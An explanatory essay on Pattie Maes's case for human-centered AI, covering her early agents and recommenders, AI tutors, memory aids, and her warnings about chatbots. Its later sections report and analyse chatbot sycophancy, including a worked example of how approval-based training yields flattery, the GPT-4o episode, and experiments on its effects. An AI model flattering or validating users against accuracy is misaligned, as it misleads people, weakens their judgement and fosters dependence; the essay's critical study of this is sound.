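# Pattie Maes's case for human-centered AI and against AI designed for engagement

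## Who Pattie Maes is and what recommendation systems taught her

Pattie Maes is a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab whose work combines AI with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In the 1990s she helped develop software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, often without waiting for instructions. She also helped develop collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on what people with similar taste liked. She now argues for human-centered AI, which its makers design and judge by what it does for its users, not only by what it can do. An older name for much of this idea is intelligence augmentation, which means using computing to make people more capable rather than to replace them.

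She objects to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the goal of the field. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. She also objects to engagement optimization, which means designing or training a product to increase how much and how often people use it. She argues that optimizing chatbots for engagement will produce systems that flatter people, isolate them and make them dependent.

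Maes earned her doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and has been at MIT since 1989, first at its AI laboratory, alongside Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks. She leads the Media Lab's Fluid Interfaces group and, with Pat Pataranutaporn, directs its Advancing Humans with AI program. The biography on the MIT Media Lab's *Pattie Maes* page also lists three companies she co-founded and a 2025 lifetime achievement award from the Association for Computing Machinery. One of the companies, Firefly, sold recommendation technology, so she draws on experience in the industry when she describes how business distorted that technology.

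### Software agents and their cartoon faces

In an interview for the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, which Masters of Scale published in about 2025, Maes traced her interest in agents to 1994, when she had just become a mother and had too much to keep track of. That July, *Communications of the ACM* published her article. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* criticized direct manipulation, the style of interface in which a user clicks, drags and types and sees the result at once. In a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions, she objected that the user has to start every task and monitor every event, and that the growing number of untrained users could not work that way on the networks to come. She wanted a program that would work more like a personal assistant and get to know its user.

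Such a program faces two problems, which the course notes in Brandeis University's *Agents* take from the article. The agent has to find out when and how to help (competence), and people have to feel comfortable delegating to it (trust). Maes's answer to both was to have the agent start out knowing little and learn gradually from the user's actions, corrections and instructions, and from other agents.

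*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) had already described a mail agent that stored each situation together with what the user did in it, such as filing a message with a certain sender and subject line in a particular folder. When a new message came in, the agent found the few stored situations most like it, scored the actions the user had taken in them, and computed a confidence level for the highest-scoring action. The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. The agent made a suggestion if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and logged what it had done. A user worried about losing mail could set a very high "do-it" threshold for deletions alone.

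A small caricature face in the corner of the screen showed which of nine states the program was in: alert, thinking, suggestion, surprised, gratified, unsure, confused, pleased or working. "Unsure" meant that confidence was below the tell-me threshold. "Working" meant that it was above the do-it threshold and the program was carrying out the task. "Pleased" meant that a suggestion the program had been unsure about had turned out to be right. Koda's 1996 MIT thesis, *Agents with Faces*, which Maes supervised, cites the 1994 article for using faces to show the user how certain the agent was.

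So the faces were a gauge, but they were also a small piece of anthropomorphic design, which makes a system seem human. The word "gratified" suggests a feeling rather than a reading. It was unclear whether the faces helped. Maes and Kozierok had so far tested both agents only with simulated users, and Koda pointed out that the reports of greater trust came from observation and interviews, not a systematic experiment. Results from other systems were mixed. In a Sony study using a card game, people found help useful and reliable when it came from an arrow, and fun when it came from a face. In Koda's own experiments with a poker game on the web, faces engaged players, and users divided into those for and those against them.

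### Collaborative filtering, worked through

Several groups share the credit for inventing collaborative filtering, which Maes's podcast host gave to her team. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described Tapestry, an experimental system from Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory for managing a stream of incoming documents. The GroupLens project began the same year. Its 1994 paper, *GroupLens*, set out a way to predict which articles readers of Usenet, an online discussion network, would like, assuming that people who agreed before will probably agree again.

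Maes's group put its own system, Ringo, online on July 1, 1994. It recommended music, mostly by e-mail. Shardanand and Maes (1995) reported in *Social Information Filtering* that it had 2,100 users by that September. A new user got a list of 125 artists and rated the familiar ones from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7 ("Can't live without it"), with 4 as neutral. Ringo then worked in three steps, shown here with a small invented example.

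Ana has rated a jazz album 7, a metal album 2 and a folk album 6. Ringo first stores these ratings as her profile.

The second step compares Ana's profile with everyone else's. Bram gave the same three albums 6, 1 and 6. Measured from the neutral 4, Ana's ratings are +3, −2 and +2, and Bram's are +2, −3 and +2. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. This total is divided by the square root of the product of their two sums of squares, √(17 × 17) = 17, so that the result cannot go above 1. That gives Bram a similarity weight of 16/17, or 0.94. Chloe, who gave the albums 5, 4 and 7, gets 0.69. Dirk, who loves metal and dislikes the rest, gave them 2, 7 and 3 and gets −0.91. A cutoff of 0.6 keeps Bram and Chloe and excludes Dirk.

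In the third step, Ringo predicts Ana's rating for each album she has not rated by taking a weighted average of Bram's and Chloe's ratings. For a string quartet that Bram rated 7 and Chloe 5, the prediction is (0.94 × 7 + 0.69 × 5) ÷ (0.94 + 0.69), or 6.2. The last column of the table, also invented, estimates how often Ana would click on each item if a website showed it to her. Ringo does not use these estimates.

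| Item | Bram | Chloe | Predicted rating for Ana | Expected clicks per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String quartet | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Live blues album | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Single about a celebrity feud | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 9 |

Ranking by predicted rating puts the quartet first and the feud single last, while ranking by expected clicks exactly reverses the order. Ana and her neighbors are the same in both cases, and a programmer could run the same three steps on records of clicks instead of ratings. The only difference is the quantity the operator chose to maximize. I picked numbers that would make the rankings disagree; often people click on what they like, and the choice matters less. It matters when people click out of curiosity on music they don't like. Ringo's designers had told users to rate artists only by how much they liked listening to them.

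Shardanand and Maes tested the method by hiding a fifth of the ratings in 1,000 real profiles and trying to predict them. Guessing each artist's average score missed by 1.3 points on the seven-point scale, and by 1.8 points for the music people loved or hated. The best version of the method cut those errors to 1.1 and 1.2 points, though it could make a prediction for only 91% of the hidden ratings.

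### How the business model chose the objective

Maes co-founded Agents Inc., which later became Firefly, to sell the technology. ADTmag's *Agents are abuzz these days* (2001) recalled that the company's website was popular but "business was not brisk". The founders had worried that a site could abuse the profiles it collected, and they had built a way to exchange profiles privately. The magazine thought Microsoft bought the company in 1998 to get this system.

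In the interview from about 2025, the host asked Maes whether recommenders trap people in bubbles. "We did anticipate that," she replied. She said her group had recommended that a system also tell people how rare their taste is and show them things they don't currently seem interested in. In the example above, Ana would occasionally get one of Dirk's favorites, which the cutoff would otherwise exclude.

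Maes says that a company's business model instead determined how it used the technology. Media sites funded by advertising gain from showing people whatever they are likely to click on. Extreme material excites people most, so users drift toward extremes. She concludes that good intentions in a research laboratory do not survive commercialization by themselves.

The 1995 paper gives some support to Maes's account of her foresight. Shardanand and Maes counted it as an advantage that their method could recommend things very different in content from what a user had liked before, and they drew part of each newcomer's list of artists at random. This shows that they valued variety, but it falls short of a warning. Firefly did anticipate one misuse and build against it, but that misuse was a breach of privacy. The rest of the evidence for her foresight is memory after thirty years. Her claim about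 advertising rests on an argument from incentives rather than on memory, and the example shows that the mechanism is possible. She offered no figures for how far real users drifted or how much of that drift recommenders caused.

### The debate with Ben Shneiderman

Ben Shneiderman, the University of Maryland computer scientist who coined the term "direct manipulation", thought agents were the wrong idea. He and Maes debated the issue at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

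Maes said an agent differs from ordinary software in that it is personalized, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. People needed such help because the web was disordered and always changing, because most new users could not even program a video recorder, and because everyone had more tasks than they could track, which leads people to delegate. Her group's Kasbah agents, for instance, would sell a used CD for their owner, asking $12 at first, going no lower than $9 and taking up to two months.

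Shneiderman wanted displays that let people see everything and control the system themselves. His best example was a plot of 4,700 young offenders, showing their age against the number of days before they had a treatment plan. His team suspected that the strange lines in it were a bug, but clicking on the points revealed drug busts, in which groups of youths from one county had been brought in on the same day on the same charge. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate that pattern, which the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. He was also concerned about responsibility, since people who can predict what a system will do can answer for the outcome, and humanlike agents blur who is answerable.

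Maes and Shneiderman both softened their positions in their second debate. In her written statement for it, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes had said that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two approaches complementary. She said that an agent still needs a good interface beside it and that users "must never feel out of control". She also agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", saying that adaptive algorithms such as collaborative filtering could be useful out of the user's sight, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. He praised Firefly and said he could not find any agents on its website.

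He also teased her that there were two Pattie Maeses, because the earlier one had written about agents appearing as living entities on the screen. She answered that he was quoting her group's separate work on animated characters. Her answer is only partly convincing, given the nine faces on the mail and calendar agents.

Two of her arguments from 1997 look weaker now, and her later statements are the best evidence against them. She said she chose applications where mistakes do little harm, so it is no big deal if an agent picks the wrong web page. That is true of a single page, but the harm she later described in recommenders came from systems repeatedly succeeding at what their owners wanted, not from mistakes. In the published transcript, neither debater asks who pays for the agent.

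The other argument was about whether agents make users dumb, an objection she attributed mainly to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. She replied that this was true to some extent but not a problem. She said she would never learn to fix a car and would rather learn other things. In the later interview, she complains that students delegate their thinking to AI and learn nothing in the process. The two views are compatible, since a skill a person is happy to do without differs from one they are at school to learn, but she did not make that distinction in 1997.

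Shneiderman returned to the dispute in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the winter of 2021. He described Maes as having advanced "a vision of machine autonomy". He granted that both views had value but argued that starting from autonomy was dangerous, citing fatal self-driving accidents and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This is a little unfair to Maes, who had kept to low-stakes uses and insisted that users be able to bypass the agent. His essay also proposes giving people control over the filters that determine what they see, by regulation if the platforms refuse, and this remedy fits recommenders better.

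Her present emphasis on human agency brings her much closer to Shneiderman's position. Both now want machines that augment people rather than replace them. His last plea in 1997 was for studies of real users doing real tasks. Her current call to test how AI models affect people's loneliness and thinking is similar in spirit, though he mostly meant performance. She still wants machines to take initiative, however. In his essay, Shneiderman prefers a small dishwasher built into an older person's table to a robot that clears the plates. Maes's group builds wearable devices that tell an older person the stove has been on for ten minutes. Because these devices act without being asked, they are still agents in the sense she used the word in the 1990s.

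## Her case for AI that strengthens memory and reasoning

Maes's devices for older people are part of a larger argument. She objects to AGI as a goal, arguing that its developers have not explained why people would want it. She thinks that whether the same technology makes people more capable depends mostly on the interface, since the same model can be used to do a student's thinking or to prompt the student to think.

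### Doubts about AGI as a goal

"I always ask why are we developing AGI," Maes said in the Masters of Scale interview, released on July 2, 2025, according to Metacast's *What humans get (and don't get) from AI, with MIT's Pattie Maes* (2025). She found it odd that many developers believe AI poses a risk to humanity and still want to build it. She did not address the argument, made by some of them, that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it should be somebody who worries about the risks. Her complaint about the field's priorities is harder to dismiss. She said companies test their models on physics problems and medical exams but treat the effect on people who rely on those models every day as something to deal with later.

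She conceded in 2025 that her view was not the dominant one. In August 2026, the Nature article *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* made a similar case for tools that amplify human expertise.

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Maes was asking the field to slow down. She wanted time to think about what the engineers' work would mean for society, according to *S'approprier l'intelligence artificielle et l'encadrer* (Lovens, 2023), an editorial in the Belgian newspaper La Libre. Asked about GPT-4 in the journalist Guillaume Grallet's *Robot ChatGPT, GPT-4*, she said it would be more useful to help people become smarter than to build machines that "match us, surpass us and replace us". Neither report mentions a deadline or a threshold. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that same month, asked all laboratories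 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no such pause followed.

Maes would like to reverse the letters in AI and speak of IA, for "intelligence augmented", Sullivan reported in *Rather than Simply Making Machines Smarter* in the spring of 2026. She wants the technology to help people become a better version of themselves. In *Mr. Maeda's Cozy AI Kitchen*, an undated MIT Media Lab conversation, she described the aim more concretely as tools that help people make better decisions.

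Her argument about interfaces reverses a problem she faced in 1994, when she had to work out how people could come to trust an agent that knew very little. According to a podcast summary, INSEAD Knowledge's *Can AI Help Build Smarter Humans?*, she now thinks the problem of competence is largely solved, and that people trust the models too much although they still make things up. In April 2025 she told VUB Today, her old university's news site, that people who use a search engine at least read the articles and form their own summary, while a chatbot gives them a finished one with a slant. She wants AI to sometimes ask a question or prompt the user to reflect instead of always answering at once, which an undated MIT Media Lab summary of a Bloomberg interview calls "productive friction".

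### A tutor that asks before it answers

Maes says a great teacher doesn't do the work for you, and her example for AI is the Socratic tutor. It would use the same underlying model as an ordinary chatbot, but instead of returning a long, authoritative text, it would ask questions that lead the student to work out the answer.

The experiment behind the idea is from early 2023, before chatbots had spread through schools. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They compared no feedback with an AI that explained its verdict and an AI that turned the same information into a question. In an invented example, someone claims that flu shots cause flu because a neighbor had the shot and then caught the flu. The explaining AI would call this invalid, because one event can follow another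 without being caused by it. The questioning AI would ask whether an event that follows another must have been caused by it. People recognized flawed statements significantly more often with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback, even though the explaining AI was always right. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, which gives the number of participants as 210, the questions also made people keener to check other sources.

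The result is surprising because only the explanation gives the answer away. But people made these better judgments with the AI's help, and a tutor has to leave students better at reasoning without it. The kind of question probably matters too. The University of Michigan describes pilot workshops in the Philippines in which researchers asked people what felt true about a message and how their identity shaped their reaction. These questions did not necessarily make people better at telling what was accurate.

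Of the later trials of AI tutors in real courses, the one reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani and colleagues, bears most directly on Maes's claim. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints and withheld solutions, or with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had practiced with the tutor did about as well as that group.

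Both versions used the same underlying model, so whether students lost ability depended on the design, much as Maes says. Students who used the tutor avoided that loss but learned no more than they would have from books. The hints were not the only difference between the versions, since teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

Other trials found gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and learning took less time, though students were tested immediately after the lesson. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi reported a trial in British secondary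 schools in which human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted. Students taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students taught by human tutors alone. None of these trials compared a tutor that asks questions with an equally well-prepared one that explains. Withholding full solutions therefore has good support, but it is still unclear whether the Socratic part of Maes's proposal helps.

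### What ready answers do to a skill

Maes also co-authored *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), the best-known study of what happens when people let a chatbot do the writing. The researchers recruited 54 people from universities around Boston to write three essays each over several months. Eighteen always used ChatGPT, 18 always used a search engine and 18 always wrote unaided. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp with EEG and estimated how strongly the signals at each electrode influenced those at the others. This connectivity was strongest in the people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from what they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

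Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which nine ChatGPT users had to write unaided and nine unaided writers got ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than practiced unaided writers had shown. Kosmyna and colleagues call this lingering effect "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but lose ability later.

The argument depends heavily on that last session. Low connectivity while a machine does the writing mainly shows that people are doing less, as expected. The evidence of a lasting effect comes from nine people, who did worse than writers who had already practiced writing unaided three times. The gap may reflect a lack of practice rather than lost ability. In a comment published in 2026, Stankovic and colleagues also criticized the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results, and urged a more conservative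 interpretation. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT damages the brain.

In one experiment, conspiracy theorists were about 20% less convinced after talking to a chatbot, an awkward counterexample to Maes's dislike of ready answers. When VUB Today's interviewer brought it up, she replied that the same technology could just as well persuade people of conspiracy theories. Later that year, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), she and her colleagues studied whether such conversations teach people to judge for themselves. For a month, 67 people sorted real news items from AI-generated ones. After each judgment, a chatbot with web search argued for the right answer for up to nine rounds. Then the participants judged new items alone.

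Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. In the unaided tests after the chats, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. This result fits Maes's warning, but Rani and colleagues also tested people before each chat and found no significant change in those tests over the month. So the loss appeared right after people had used the AI, and it is unclear how long it lasts. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom with the task could explain some of the drop. The researchers also designed the chatbot to persuade, so they tested the kind of AI Maes objects to and did not test her alternative.

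### Memoro

*Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) describes a memory aid that her group built. Its headset plays sound through the bones of the skull, so the wearer can still hear other people. The software transcribes everything the microphone picks up and keeps the last 75 characters as the current context. It cuts older text into blocks, turns each block into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with the time.

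Suppose the wearer is in a supermarket, has just said "I have bought eggs and bread", and can't remember the rest of the list. The wearer holds a button and asks what the third thing was. The software combines the question with the current context, finds the ten stored blocks closest to it in meaning, and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. The software then shortens the answer to the missing word, and the wearer hears "Bananas". In Queryless Mode, the wearer only presses the button mid-sentence, and the model infers the question.

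Zulfikar and colleagues tested Memoro with 20 people aged 18 to 32. Each person listened to short introductions to fictional people, which contained too many details to remember, and then talked about them with a researcher. Everyone tried every condition, including a wordier version not shown in the table.

| | No aid | Asking a question | Queryless Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recall (0–100) | 43.1 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
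| Difficulty of recall (0–100) | 65.4 | 26.8 | 34.0 |
| Naturalness of the conversation (1–7) | 5.75 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| Correct answers from the device | – | 84% | 70.7% |

These are participants' own ratings, except for the device's accuracy. Half of the participants liked Queryless Mode best, although it gave a wrong answer almost a quarter of the time. Four preferred no aid, including the only two who had rated their memory as extremely good.

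Maes now presents Memoro as a device for people like her mother, who is 95, writes down whatever anyone tells her and then can't read her own handwriting. Residents of a housing complex for older people in Newton, Massachusetts, advised on the design, and ten older adults used the device for two weeks. Maes told Sullivan that they found it useful, but she gave no measurements. There is better evidence for a related project with a narrower job, finding lost objects. In *MemPal* (2025), Maniar, Chan and colleagues tested a voice assistant in the homes of 15 older adults, who did better with it than without it.

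Recording other people's conversations raises a problem of consent. In the 2025 interview, Maes said that wearers have a big button announcing that they are recording, that the device stores all data locally, and that her group had to add a way to delete memories. She thinks both parties to a conversation should have to consent and be able to request deletion afterward. The button doesn't meet that standard, because it informs people of the recording without asking for their consent. Local storage also protected less than it seems to, at least in the 2024 prototype, which used Google's service to transcribe speech and an OpenAI model to write the answers. Zulfikar and colleagues acknowledged that their design did not yet deal with privacy and suggested that a later version might store notes instead of transcripts.

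As tested so far, Memoro replaces memory rather than building it. Nobody has reported checking whether wearers remember more or less once they take the headset off. Higher confidence is weak evidence of better memory, because people tend to overestimate how accurate their memory is, as Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) found in *Pixel Memories*, when they studied summaries of people's recorded lives. A newer voice assistant, *REMORA* (2026), has the same gap in its evidence. Its pilot tested the device's memory more than the participants', because it had ten people with memory difficulties ask the device for details of earlier conversations.

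There is also reason to expect some loss, because retrieving a fact strengthens the memory of it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students either reread a passage or practice recalling it. A week later, those who practiced recall remembered 56% of it, compared with 42% for those who reread it. Someone who presses a button at the first hesitation skips that practice.

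Prompts can work differently from answers, though. Berry and colleagues (2007) studied a woman with severe amnesia who regularly reviewed photographs from a camera worn around her neck. She eventually recalled about 80% of the events, and still remembered them after months without seeing the pictures. The study covers only one patient. Maes described a similar approach in 2025, when she said a concise answer can be enough to "trigger your memory". Zulfikar and colleagues propose a version of Memoro that gives clues, which would make it more like the tutor.

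Maes's mother already has a failing memory, so it hardly matters if the device replaces it. Friction helps people who can still gain or keep an ability, but it would be an obstacle for a 95-year-old who has forgotten what the doctor said. Replacing memory is more questionable for healthy people in their twenties, the group the 2024 study tested.

### What an assistant cannot do

The best argument against Maes is that keeping a person at the center of every task would give up much of what AI is good for. An assistant depends on the person it helps, so it can do little when that person is slow, tired or stuck.

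Two results from 2026 give the argument some support. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million miles of driverless travel and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. California barred the cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. Still, if the figure is anywhere near right, removing the driver has spared many people injury, and it would be unreasonable to object that the passengers are not becoming better drivers.

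Maes could reply that a self-driving car is not AGI, and that society can have such cars without aiming for machines that replace people at nearly everything. That reply is reasonable for cars but less convincing for the mathematics, where a machine did what generations of very capable people had failed to do. Her own prototypes also depend partly on the race she criticizes. Memoro ran on GPT-3, and Queryless Mode went wrong mainly because the model got the context wrong, a problem that more capable models should reduce.

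### People with AI against AI alone

Whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone is partly an empirical question. If a doctor working alone gets 60% of cases right, an AI gets 80%, and the two together get 70%, then the AI has helped the doctor, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

That pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought gains where people had been better than the AI and losses where the AI had been better. It also worked better for creating something than for deciding something. The AI systems were mostly older and weaker, and as models overtake people at more tasks, combinations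 that do worse than the AI alone should become more common.

Medical studies with newer models had similar results. Goh and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave about 1,300 members of the public medical scenarios to assess. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them.

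These results may justify leaving the person out of a well-specified diagnosis, but a patient at home can't be left out, because somebody has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to go to the hospital. The models contained the knowledge and people failed to get it out, so the interface made the difference, as Maes has long argued. Of her claims, this one holds up best, and the Turkish exam results also support it.

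Her preference for augmentation over autonomy is only partly justified. She has little to support a general claim that assisted people get better results than AI alone, and the evidence is increasingly against it. But she usually argues from how AI affects the people who use it, and high scores for the AI don't refute that argument. A school essay matters for what the student learns by writing it, so a better one written by a machine is no gain. Her case for keeping the human at the center is much weaker for a diagnosis, which matters mostly for being right.

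## Her warnings about flattering chatbots, humanlike companions and dependence

About 10% of American adults use chatbots for advice or emotional support and 4% for companionship, according to KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* (August 2026). Maes worries that such chatbots will agree with people too readily, pass themselves off as human and make people dependent on them.

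### Bubbles of one

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. Maes thinks it could divide people more than social media has. In *Echo Chambers of One*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast from May 15, 2025, she warned of "bubbles of one". In such a bubble, a person and an agreeable AI confirm each other's views until the person has a worldview that nobody else shares, whereas the bubbles that recommenders create include other people.

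That July she told Masters of Scale that almost every day she got an email from somebody who believed they had "seen the light", were the chosen one, or had discovered that AI is sentient and needs protection from being shut down. These emails show that such spirals happen, but they are weak evidence of how often, since people in that state are especially likely to write to a well-known AI researcher.

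A company can make a chatbot flattering without meaning to. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Suppose a user asks whether it was smart to quit a job with no savings. One reply congratulates the user and another warns of the risk, and people rate the congratulations 5.5 out of 7 and the warning 5.0. A standard form of this training multiplies the odds of the first reply against the second by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward, here 0.5, and β controls how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behavior. With β at 0.25, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A model that initially gave each reply half the time would end up congratulating the user 88% of the time, although people only slightly preferred that reply.

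Training on approval doesn't have to produce this result. If the developer also rewards accuracy, and the congratulations lose 0.6 points for inaccuracy, d becomes −0.1 and the model congratulates only 40% of the time.

OpenAI got this balance wrong in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *How a world of companion bots could erode our conscience* gives an example of the model's flattery that spring, when it called a user "among the most intellectually vibrant and broadly interesting" people it had ever dealt with. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

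The best evidence on what flattery does to people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, though the forum's users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are now several generations old, so current rates may differ.

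The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, participants chatted with an AI for eight turns about a real conflict of their own. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed participants' answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical replies.

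| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machinelike tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who got criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back.

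The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, and its effects are the smallest. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel in the right. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The experiments support the first step toward a bubble of one, in which agreement makes a person surer, but the live chat was a single conversation, and the experiments don't show views growing more extreme over weeks.

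Pataranutaporn described an experiment that showed a feedback loop between users and a chatbot. His group told some people that the chatbot cared about them, others that it was manipulative and others that it was just code. They all used the same model, but each group talked to it differently, and its replies changed in response.

The best reply to Maes on sycophancy is that OpenAI quickly withdrew its GPT-4o update, which shows that a company can notice the problem and correct it. But that update was so flattering that it became a joke. The ratings in Cheng's experiments show that milder flattery pleases users, so a company guided by user satisfaction would see no reason to correct it.

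### Opinions that shift unnoticed

Maes also worries about chatbots with biases of their own. In April 2025 she told VUB Today that people who use a biased model every day, such as one that downplays climate change, gradually adopt its bias without noticing. In the May podcast she credited similar findings to Mor Naaman at Cornell. She gave no numbers in either interview.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit her claim that people don't notice. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI, but it swayed them just as much. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" even though it was only repeating their own view.

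When VUB Today brought up the chatbot that weakened conspiracy beliefs, Maes replied that everything depends on how the bot is trained. That is reasonable, but if developers can train a chatbot to argue against what a user believes, then bubbles of one result from design choices, and other choices could prevent them. She seems happy to accept this, since in the same interview she asked for AI that challenges people's views. Her reply leaves open who decides which views a chatbot should challenge. A company that steers millions of people toward true beliefs is using the same unnoticed influence that worries her.

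### Should a chatbot talk about itself?

In the May 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Maes said that an AI should not talk as if it had beliefs, intentions, goals or experiences, because it has none. The host asked whether even a remark like "That's a really interesting idea" was a fake emotion, and she agreed. She said such talk encourages people to see the AI as more human and more intelligent. Her own mail agent would have broken this rule with its "gratified" face.

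Some people dispute her premise, at least about experiences. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published essays about long conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which he had come to regard as conscious. Asked what it was like to be Claude, the model said it did not know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, thinks Dawkins has "gone a bit mad" and notes that the model's training data no doubt included the philosophy paper the question alluded to. That is a good reason not to treat the reply as evidence of experience, but it doesn't prove that Claude has none, and Maes stated her premise as a plain fact.

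The premise is even weaker for goals and intentions. Her Kasbah agents of the 1990s had a goal, in the ordinary sense people use for software, of getting a good price for their owner's CD. A present-day agent that is about to delete a folder should tell its user so, which means stating an intention. If designers banned such sentences, users would be less able to predict what the program will do, which was Shneiderman's concern in 1997. Beliefs are less clear, because philosophers disagree about whether a belief needs a conscious holder or is just information that guides behavior.

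For claims about experiences, though, the rule doesn't depend on the premise. If nobody can tell whether Claude feels anything, Anthropic has no good grounds for letting it tell customers that a chat felt engaging. A rule against claiming feelings that nobody can verify would give Maes most of what she wants. But if Dawkins turned out to be right, the rule would do harm by keeping a conscious system from reporting what it feels.

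The narrower rule still needs evidence that such talk does harm, and so far there is little. In Cheng's first experiment, a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize. This suggests that changing a chatbot's tone would not prevent the effects of flattery. But each participant read only one reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that talks about its feelings makes people more attached to it.

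Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, goes further than Maes. "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots," she told Laine Perfas that October in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026). Maes's rule would allow a chatbot to say "I found three articles" but not "I loved the second one", while Turkle objects to the "I" in both. Maes also thinks AI could help people work through difficulties with friends and family. But according to MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*, Turkle calls the idea that people use chatbots to practice for real conversations a "myth", because the chatbot's total acceptance becomes an end in itself.

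One of the interviews in Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy* is with a financial consultant she calls Brian. He had recently broken up with a woman who said he was emotionally unavailable, and he asked his chatbot whether she had a point. Turkle told Dizikes (2026), in *Who we become when we talk to machines*, that people take a machine's "pretend empathy" for the real thing and then find the people around them not empathetic enough. Her interviews illustrate how this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

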